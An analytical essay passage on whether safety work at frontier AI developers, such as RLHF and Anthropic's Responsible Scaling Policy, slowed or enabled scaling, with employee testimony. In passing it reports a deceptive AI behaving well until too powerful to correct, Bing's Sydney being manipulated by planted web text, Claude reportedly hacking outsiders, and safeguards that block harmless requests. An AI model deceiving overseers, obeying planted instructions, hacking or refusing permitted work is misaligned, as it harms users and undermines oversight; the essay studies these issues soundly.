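Researchers should separately measure support for the inspection bill, support for a larger model, and how much people like Halden, because these attitudes can change independently. In a survey across seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. This finding is only correlational, but it suggests that a company could become more popular without weakening support for regulation.

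Comparing the four groups would show whether acceptance rose, but not whether the rise was warranted. To help find out, researchers could vary the true account, telling some people that the filter blocks one request in ten and others that it blocks nine in ten. If both versions raised acceptance by the same amount, people would be rewarding Halden for trying, regardless of how well the filter worked. If acceptance rose much more for the better filter, people would at least be responding to the size of the improvement.

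Such an experiment would need about 485 people in each of four groups, or 1,940 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, the higher of Kuper and Bott's corrected estimates for moral licensing. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 1,570 per group. An effect that small could still matter if a vote on the bill were close, so finding no effect in a few hundred people wouldn't show that the charge against the companies is false.

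Researchers can easily control the texts about an invented company, but the company has no reputation, so the results may understate any halo effect for a real developer. A study of a real developer would have to use safety work that independent experts had checked, and tell participants who read exaggerated claims, before they left, that the claims were false. Many participants would also already have firm opinions about the company, which could make any effect harder to detect.

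The choice of participants matters just as much. Members of the public are easy to recruit, but legislators' staff, regulators, investors and job applicants have more direct influence over scaling. A survey of voters would miss the effect if officials relaxed after reading a true account but the public didn't. The environmental experiments by Malhotra and colleagues show that officials and activists will take part in such research.

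## Case histories of safety work at frontier developers

Safety work may take years to affect how much a developer scales, but two pieces of work have histories long enough to examine for such effects. One is a training method that began as alignment research and became part of ChatGPT. The other is Anthropic's written policy on when it would stop scaling, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The questions for each are whether the developer described the work accurately, whether the work slowed scaling or enabled it, how it did so, and what would probably have happened without it.

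### Training a model on people's choices

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. This works for a game with a score, but nobody can write a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to judge the results instead.

A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices. The main system then trained on the reward model's scores, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. If r is a clip's score, the predicted chance that someone prefers clip A to clip B is

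P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. About an hour of human judging was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from the beginning as useful for both capability and safety. They argued that many useful tasks have no obvious reward, so solving this problem would make reinforcement learning much more widely useful. They said the same difficulty lay behind worries that AI systems would pursue goals their makers hadn't intended.

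Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word on a web page, not to do what a user asks. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers that models had produced. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, and used the reward model's scores to train the language model further. It called the result InstructGPT.

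The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### From alignment research to a product

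When OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but collecting data slightly differently. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that the chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. It also reports that Microsoft was building the technology into Office and its Bing search engine through a $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

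OpenAI's researchers had described the method fairly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models were neither fully aligned nor fully safe, and usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

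The word "alignment" is easier to dispute. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to make them work well for a particular use. They distinguished their own work by its aim of advancing the alignment of general-purpose models. A customer couldn't infer that aim from the product, so a reader could find nothing false in the paper and still think the label made a commercial improvement sound too much like safety progress.

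The research also contained an argument against scaling. The last stage of training the largest InstructGPT model used about 1.6% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

But OpenAI could do both. A cheap step that makes a large model more useful also raises the return on building the next one, which is technical enabling. Ouyang and colleagues welcomed the low cost because they thought developers might not adopt an alignment method with a high "alignment tax", a loss of performance on other tasks.

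RLHF may also have made OpenAI more willing to release a chatbot. In a later debate about RLHF, one commenter guessed that it helped only modestly with producing good answers but helped more with avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a product largely on how well it avoids bad answers. If RLHF led OpenAI to release something it would otherwise have held back, that would be risk compensation. There is much less evidence of legitimation. People mostly seem to have used ChatGPT because it was useful, and it is hard to find anyone whose view of scaling changed because OpenAI described part of the training as alignment.

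### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published about two months after the launch, Christiano (2023) defended his part in the research. He had first written about the approach in 2015 and had never expected the simple version to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too powerful to correct.

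Christiano was more interested in elaborate methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. These also depended on learning from expensive human judgements. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered that impractical, so they had little interest in how such learning might go wrong. He wanted to get the simple version working so that they would study its failures. He also thought researchers would learn more about those failures by building the system than by arguing about it in advance.

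He wasn't persuaded by the case that RLHF had done harm. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF made little difference to companies' revenue at the time. He expected it to matter more later, but thought somebody would almost certainly have developed it by then anyway. He added that safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

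Christiano objected to slowing AI down by leaving it unhelpful. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He argued that if AI seemed less useful than it could be, people would underestimate it, and spending would jump once they realised their mistake. He expected most of the best safety research to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, and he wanted less room for a sudden jump in spending on them at that point.

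If that is right, some of the extra scaling caused by RLHF was useful preparation. But the argument assumes that a delay would end in a rush. One commenter replied that it would be better for people to agree not to rush then either. If governments or researchers used the delay well, it would be worth much more than Christiano suggested.

He later added a footnote with numbers, which he called a wild guess. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

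### Days, weeks or years

A commenter on the post thought Christiano was badly wrong about ChatGPT. He believed ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. He knew of only one other developer with its own RLHF system, Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

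Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when few people had noticed how good language models had become. Programmers had been able to use the basic models for almost a year. He thought OpenAI could have had similar success without RLHF by training on good examples of dialogue.

The two then found they disagreed less about the money than it had seemed. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. They still disagreed about what the increase meant. The commenter thought this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go to companies pursuing that goal directly. He also worried that companies as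 large as Google and Microsoft would be less careful and harder to regulate.

| What is imagined away | Who made the estimate | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days to powerful AI |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks to general AI |
| The release of ChatGPT | The commenter | 8 to 16 weeks to general AI |
| OpenAI | A critic of Anthropic's founders | At least a few years to a product like ChatGPT |

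All of these estimates are guesses, and much of their range comes from differences in what is hypothetically removed. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, the commenter's figures imply that the method brought general AI forward by four to eight weeks. The estimate in years is for removing the whole company, and it measures the time to a chatbot rather than to general AI.

The critic who made that last estimate describes Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists. The critic blames the damage on a group of safety-minded researchers who scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, published results that showed competitors how to do the same, and used RLHF to make the models fit to sell. Google had the technology but held back until ChatGPT alarmed its executives. The critic gives RLHF little credit for safety, arguing that customers and regulators would have forced any company to remove a chatbot's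 worst behaviour.

That last point weakens the case against RLHF. If companies would have had to fix their chatbots' behaviour anyway, they would have found some way to make them fit to sell. The criticism of scaling is stronger, and Christiano partly shares it. He thought the main argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their involvement in training language models, not RLHF.

Christiano faces a similar difficulty. If others would soon have developed RLHF without him, they would soon have provided its safety benefits too. When a commenter raised this, he replied that doing things sooner matters. It does, but for the harm as well as the benefit. The net effect was positive only if safety researchers gained more from having the method early than everyone else lost from having more capable AI early, and neither side had measured this.

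Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, briefly looked like a natural experiment in deploying a model without RLHF. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that the commenter called it economically unviable, and he believed, based on another user's guess, that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. It could also search the web, and users planted text online to manipulate it.

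Two OpenAI models offer a slightly better comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons showing real but modest differences between them. But the data may have differed as well as the method, and average scores reveal little about how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave.

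Anthropic's experience in 2022 also bears on whether a chatbot like ChatGPT was about to appear anyway. According to Futurism, Dario Amodei says he decided that summer not to release a powerful model because he worried about the risks. If so, Anthropic could have launched before OpenAI. But Anthropic had ties to OpenAI, so this is poor evidence that an unconnected company was equally close.

### A promise to stop

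Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was supposed to limit scaling directly. Anthropic (2023) called it a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". The policy covered catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, it set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

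In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's interest in scaling policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy. The promise remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, which begins by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels.

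The same test in such a policy can block a model's release or justify it. Halden, the invented chatbot company, might adopt one and find that its new model could help an amateur make a virus. The policy would forbid a release while Halden's filter was too weak, but once the company improved the filter enough to meet the standard, the policy would become its best argument for releasing the model. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how demanding the standard is, who decides whether the company has met it, and what happens if it hasn't.

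Anthropic claims in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that earlier versions acted as a "forcing function", a deadline or goal that made staff do difficult safety work they might otherwise have set aside for commercial priorities. This is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible because a safety team can cite a public standard when it asks for money and staff.

It is less clear that the pledge to pause ever bound Anthropic. The company wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while others went ahead, had "not yet arisen". This suggests that in nearly two and a half years the pledge had never made Anthropic stop alone. Perhaps its safeguards had kept up with its models, as the policy intended. If so, nobody had seen the pledge tested when stopping would have been expensive.

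### What version 3 changed

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

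The gap between Anthropic's commitments and the industry recommendation is small for today's better-understood dangers. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and it expects to meet the industry standard too. The gap is much larger for AI that could do the work of top research teams. The industry recommendation is that developers of such AI make a strong argument that it would not make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and the chance that the models themselves have dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, examine its models'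 behaviour, and publish what it finds, but it does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping model training at Anthropic "wouldn't actually help anyone". He also said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Futurism adds that Anthropic blamed an anti-regulatory political climate, because no laws bound its competitors to similar rules.

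Some promises to delay remain, but most depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which currently means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
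| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in the situation that worries it most, when careless competitors are level with it or close behind. It would still have to maintain its protections against weapons misuse and publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its decision relied heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, would both have to approve the report. They could refuse,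 but the policy doesn't require them to.

Another weakness of conditional promises is that they give companies little reason to establish a good standard, though they can preserve one that already exists. Suppose three evenly matched companies adopt this policy and all fail to contain the risk. Each can see that the other two have failed, so it may carry on without breaking its promise. If all three had succeeded, the same policy would stop any of them from becoming less careful than the others. Anthropic seems to acknowledge this weakness, since it writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers. Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to slow down together follows the same reasoning.

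The collective action argument deserves some weight, because in the models discussed earlier, a cautious company that falls behind can leave a reckless one in the lead. But Anthropic describes only one way that competitors might respond. If they are racing partly because of Anthropic, a pause might let them slow down too. The argument is also convenient, because any developer, including those that care least about safety, can make it about its competitors.

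### A revised promise

A company breaks a promise if it does what the promise forbids while the promise is still in force. Anthropic changed the wording openly, gave its reasons, and had said from the start that the policy would evolve. Version 3.0 therefore revises the promise, and doesn't by itself show that Anthropic ever trained or released a model that an earlier version prohibited.

Critics can reply that this lets the company off too easily, because a developer that can rewrite a rule whenever it becomes burdensome never needs to break it. Such a rule restrains the developer only when it is easy to follow. Futurism called Anthropic's reasoning "spurious" and said that the change contradicted the company's whole reason for existing. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

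Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity on the day of the change, helps explain how both sides could feel misunderstood. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he admitted that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself to commitments it couldn't later abandon.

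The disclosure test, which asks whether acceptance would survive if people knew every relevant fact, has a mixed result here. Some people may have supported Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 because they thought it had given up the power to continue without adequate safeguards. Any such support rested on a false belief that a closer reading of the policy would have corrected. Anthropic hadn't hidden the facts, but it had given the pledge far more prominence than the exceptions. Other people knew about the exceptions and still thought better of a company willing to write such a policy. Their acceptance was legitimation, and version 3.0 didn't necessarily change it.

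Futurism pointed out that on the day of the announcement, Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, reportedly told Amodei to loosen the limits on military use of Claude or face penalties. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The timing is weak evidence that this threat led to the revision, because the dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the revision dealt with when to pause over catastrophic risks. A detailed policy also takes longer than a day to write. Political pressure may still have mattered more generally, since Anthropic itself remarked on the climate for regulation.

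In one respect, version 3.0 is more candid than a firm pledge would be, because Anthropic commits to saying when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from competitors' systems. Yet an accurate policy can still reassure people more than it should. A lawmaker might see a long report, a table of thresholds and an outside reviewer, and conclude that the problem is under control. She might conclude this even from an accurate report that explains why Anthropic decided to proceed despite a serious risk.

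The policy has had a more visible influence on lawmakers than on Anthropic's scaling. Anthropic said when it announced the first version that it hoped to inspire policymakers and other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks, and GovAI reports that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is evidence against the claim that voluntary policies only prevent legislation.

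Companies' safety frameworks may have led lawmakers to pass AI laws sooner, but weaker ones than they would have passed otherwise, though we can't tell from the laws alone. Some campaigners opposed the frameworks in 2023 because they expected governments to copy them instead of adopting stricter rules, such as those that already applied to medical devices. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary schemes can weaken demand for regulation once nearly a whole industry joins.

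### What outsiders can check

It is now easier to check whether Anthropic follows the procedures in its policy than whether the policy keeps its models safe. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report appears every three to six months, as promised. Anyone can also follow changes to the policy, because Anthropic lists the earlier versions and provides marked-up copies of the latest ones. By 8 July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, its fourth update in less than five months, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a commitment needs this record to find out which wording was in force.

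Judging whether the risk is low requires information that the company controls. Anthropic may remove trade secrets and dangerous details from its public reports. It promises an external review when a report covers highly capable models and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, but Anthropic's leaders or its trust decide whether both conditions apply. A third party separately reviews each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but that review explicitly excludes whether the procedures worked.

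The rules for external reviewers are stronger. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. If Anthropic follows these rules, reviewers could catch a false safety claim that the public would miss. They could also conclude that the company shouldn't continue even if every statement in the report is accurate, but the policy gives them no power to stop it.

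### The missing comparison

Neither case history can show what would have happened without the safety work, for example if Christiano had worked on something else in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT with a chat window, free access, a better underlying model and RLHF all at once, so even perfect records of its success wouldn't show how much each contributed. Similarly, Anthropic kept scaling both under its pledge to pause and after weakening it, which is consistent with its policy having achieved nothing or having improved the safeguards at every step.

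Famous cases are also a biased sample. People still argue about RLHF because it was used in one of the fastest-growing products in history. A safety method that made no difference to sales would not attract the same argument, and if managers dropped a model because of a test result, the public might never find out. If critics study only the commercial successes, safety work will look more closely tied to scaling than it is.

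Developers also wrote much of the record. Christiano estimated his own effect on AI progress, and Anthropic explained its own change of policy. The detail and awkward admissions in their accounts make them more credible, but people are poor judges of what they would have done in different circumstances. Evidence recorded before the outcome would be the most useful. If managers had to write down, before each safety test, whether they would release the model without the new safeguard, outsiders could later compare those answers with what the company did. Those records would still not cover the reactions of competitors, investors and lawmakers, which most of the disagreement over ChatGPT is about.

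## What current and former employees report

Employees of a frontier developer know whether their colleagues believe the company's safety claims, so their testimony is useful evidence about sincerity. They know much less about how lawmakers, investors and competitors react to safety work, and an accusation of legitimation depends on those reactions.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic itself could play an important part in this. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI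 far more capable than people.

Carlsmith still thought Anthropic was probably good for the world. Frontier developers are well placed to do useful work, such as studying the newest models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and supporting regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He thought the industry would be worse without Anthropic, but warned that this comparison has to include whatever its staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

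His decision to join didn't depend on this judgement. He accepted that joining a harmful organisation usually strengthens it, but thought a particular person's work there could still do more good than harm. He thought some people he knew were right to work on safety at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

A safety researcher's presence at a company doesn't show that the researcher approves of it, though outsiders may assume so. Carlsmith took seriously the worry that safety-minded staff signal more endorsement than they intend and so promote "wrongful amounts of trust" in their employer, which would give the company unwarranted legitimacy.

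He published the essay partly to make clear how much he did and didn't endorse, but people who heard only that he had taken the job missed his caveats. One reader commented that the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another found him so thoughtful and earnest that they felt good about his move. The second comment suggests how an employee's good character could reflect well on an employer even after a frank disclosure, though neither comment was about whether scaling is acceptable.

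In a footnote, he discussed evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. He found it plausible that the company's stated reluctance to do this had helped its credibility. He also believed the reluctance was genuine, because Anthropic had at times held back to its own disadvantage, and he distinguished abandoning a sincere intention from breaking a promise. If he is right, Anthropic gained some trust honestly and kept it after the reason for it had weakened. But he hadn't yet started work there when he wrote the essay, so it is better evidence of his own sincerity than of anyone else's.

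### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company "is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. According to him, many executives and senior researchers choose words that sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. His account counts against the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. It also suggests that the public hears a milder warning than colleagues do, so some people who accept scaling might stop accepting it if they heard the private version.

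Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track for one. A company trying to exaggerate its progress on safety would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to write this.

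Stanciuc also points out that Coxon didn't call either company's safety work fake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. However, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and someone who works on pretraining may see little of how managers decide whether a model is safe to release.

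Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. This shows that opponents of scaling can use what insiders tell them, but not that Coxon changed Sanders's mind, since Sanders already wanted to regulate AI.

### Zarkesh's letter

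Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, researched ways to train models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. About three months after leaving, he published the open letter *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He writes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Dario Amodei is driven by immense care for the world. He also praises the company's alignment research and its decisions to admit outside evaluators, delay its next major training run and move many capabilities researchers to safety work.

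He nevertheless finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect. If you think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety. You also have a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors, because the case for going fast depends on distrusting them.

Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He believes Anthropic significantly sped up the race by advancing the technology and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He argues that Chinese developers also gained through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. He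 is more concerned that Anthropic's distrust of competitors and of China has made cooperation harder.

The letter is strong evidence of sincerity because its author criticises what his former colleagues do but fully credits their good intentions. It is weaker evidence about effects. Outsiders can check whether the strategy changed, but an ordinary wish for revenue could have caused the same changes. Anthropic's better models would also cause most of the acceleration he describes, whatever anyone thought of its safety research.

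The letter describes legitimation among Anthropic's own staff, who could accept scaling because they saw it as part of a safety mission. Zarkesh says he joined in large part because he believed his colleagues were altruistic, and he then worked on making models more capable. Whether this increased scaling overall depends on what he would have done otherwise. If he would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic's reputation mainly changed who employed him.

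He worries that Anthropic will now find it hard to support any agreement to slow down that would make it lose an advantage. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well they predict text, and he saw this as a step towards a shared way of pacing progress. But he admits that OpenAI may favour this measure for competitive reasons, and that there will be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism. If Anthropic objected, even its own staff might struggle to tell whether they had a good reason or were protecting their lead.

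### Amodei and Calvin's lists

In October 2026 Anthropic faced criticism over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill that it had shared with Congress. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company still wasn't really addressing the central issue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied to Calvin two days later by citing nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

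Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. He also wrote that its safeguards against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones.

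The other decisions were:

- helping to pass California's SB 53 and arguing for a stronger version
- calling for the government to have the power to block model releases
- taking a public stand against the American defence department in February
- supporting limits on chip exports to China, which caused trouble with partners Anthropic depends on
- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
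- publishing detailed reports on AI's risks
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The blogger Zvi set out Calvin's own list of nine items and summarised Amodei's answers.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| A team designing chips, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that predates his call for companies to slow down | Anthropic kept scaling |
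| The revised scaling policy, and a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility | Its promises restrict it less than they once seemed to |
| A letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill, which would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better | What it told or proposed to lawmakers may have served its own interests |

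Amodei's list is reasonable evidence of sincerity, because a company that wanted only to look careful would choose easier gestures than keeping its best model off the market for four months. But most of the evidence about what Anthropic sacrificed comes from him. Zvi agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of the decisions. A decision that hurts the company at first can also benefit it later by improving its reputation. And holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow research on the next model.

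Most of Calvin's list has little to do with deception, since a company can sign computing deals openly. The letter to Congress comes closest to deception. It said that a misconfiguration best explained the hacking incidents and that they were not evidence of "misaligned goals", and Anthropic later walked this back. The letter may have misled lawmakers even if the people who wrote it believed it at the time.

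Anthropic could have sincerely made every sacrifice on Amodei's list and then relied on the resulting trust to do everything on Calvin's, as critics who worry about legitimation would expect. But both lists could also be accurate if the company's safety work had changed nobody's mind about scaling, because neither covers what lawmakers, investors or customers would have done without that work.

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that the technology can be built responsibly, and that a company at the frontier can do this much more effectively. A successful demonstration would presumably also persuade some people that building the technology is acceptable. The strategy therefore risks legitimizing that work even if it goes as intended, though the legitimacy could be warranted.

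### Less specific complaints

Other departing employees have described pressure, but not in enough detail to show what it led to. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say which values people had set aside or which decisions had suffered. His letter is some evidence that well-intentioned employees face strong pressure at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company misled anyone.

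Landymore also recalls two complaints about OpenAI. A former member of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, said the company put "newer, shinier products" ahead of user safety. Before leaving OpenAI, economics researcher Tom Cunningham told colleagues that the company had turned his team into a propaganda arm and discouraged it from publishing research on AI's harms.

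Cunningham's complaint bears most directly on deception, because a company can mislead by publishing only favourable results. But the complaint was about economic research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI treated safety research the same way. None of this testimony describes what people at Google DeepMind believe.

### Shares, approval and silence

Employees who own shares in a developer can lose money if it slows down. Carlsmith acknowledged that this could affect his judgement, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. Coxon told Axios that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which Mint reported would have taken six months. Zarkesh stayed for nearly two years, so he probably received shares, and he published his criticism a week after they began trading. Neither Coxon nor Zarkesh had an obvious financial reason to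 criticise the company.

Money may not be the strongest influence on people who stay. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. He wrote that biases are hard to notice among intelligent, well-intentioned people who share them, and that he hadn't understood how much motivated reasoning he was doing until he left. But people who leave also have a decision to justify, and new friends who may agree with them.

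Confidentiality limits what employees can tell outsiders. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. These terms are fairly generous, but they cover the part of the company he will know best. He said that if such restrictions kept him from writing what he wanted to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

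Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company. Carlsmith thought this was bad, though he noted that Anthropic had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. He also thought a public comment Sam McCandlish made on the company's behalf had suggested a misleading picture of the agreements, though McCandlish later clarified it. While the agreements remained secret, outsiders couldn't tell a contented former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet. This weakens the argument that real safety-washing would have led to public resignations.

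Even without such agreements, the people who speak publicly are an unusual group. Many people who think nobody should build this technology never apply to a frontier developer, and contented employees have little reason to write open letters. Landymore adds that resignation letters sometimes advertise a new company, although Sharma hoped to study poetry and Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

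### What an insider can know

How much testimony should change someone's mind depends on what the witness could see. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30% chance that managers at Halden, the invented company with the virus filter, know that its safety work is worthless. A safety engineer then leaves and says the work was sincere. If 60% of such engineers would say this about an honest company and 10% would say it about a dishonest one, the lawmaker should lower her estimate to about 7%. If the witness instead worked on a distant team, perhaps 50% of such people would say the same about a dishonest company because they hadn't noticed anything wrong, and her estimate should fall only to about 26%.

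Statements by people such as Hubinger, who work on safety and admit how little they have solved, should therefore reduce suspicion of conscious deception more than statements by people who saw little of that work. But even these statements can't rule out that a few managers mislead the public, or that sincere people overrate their own work.

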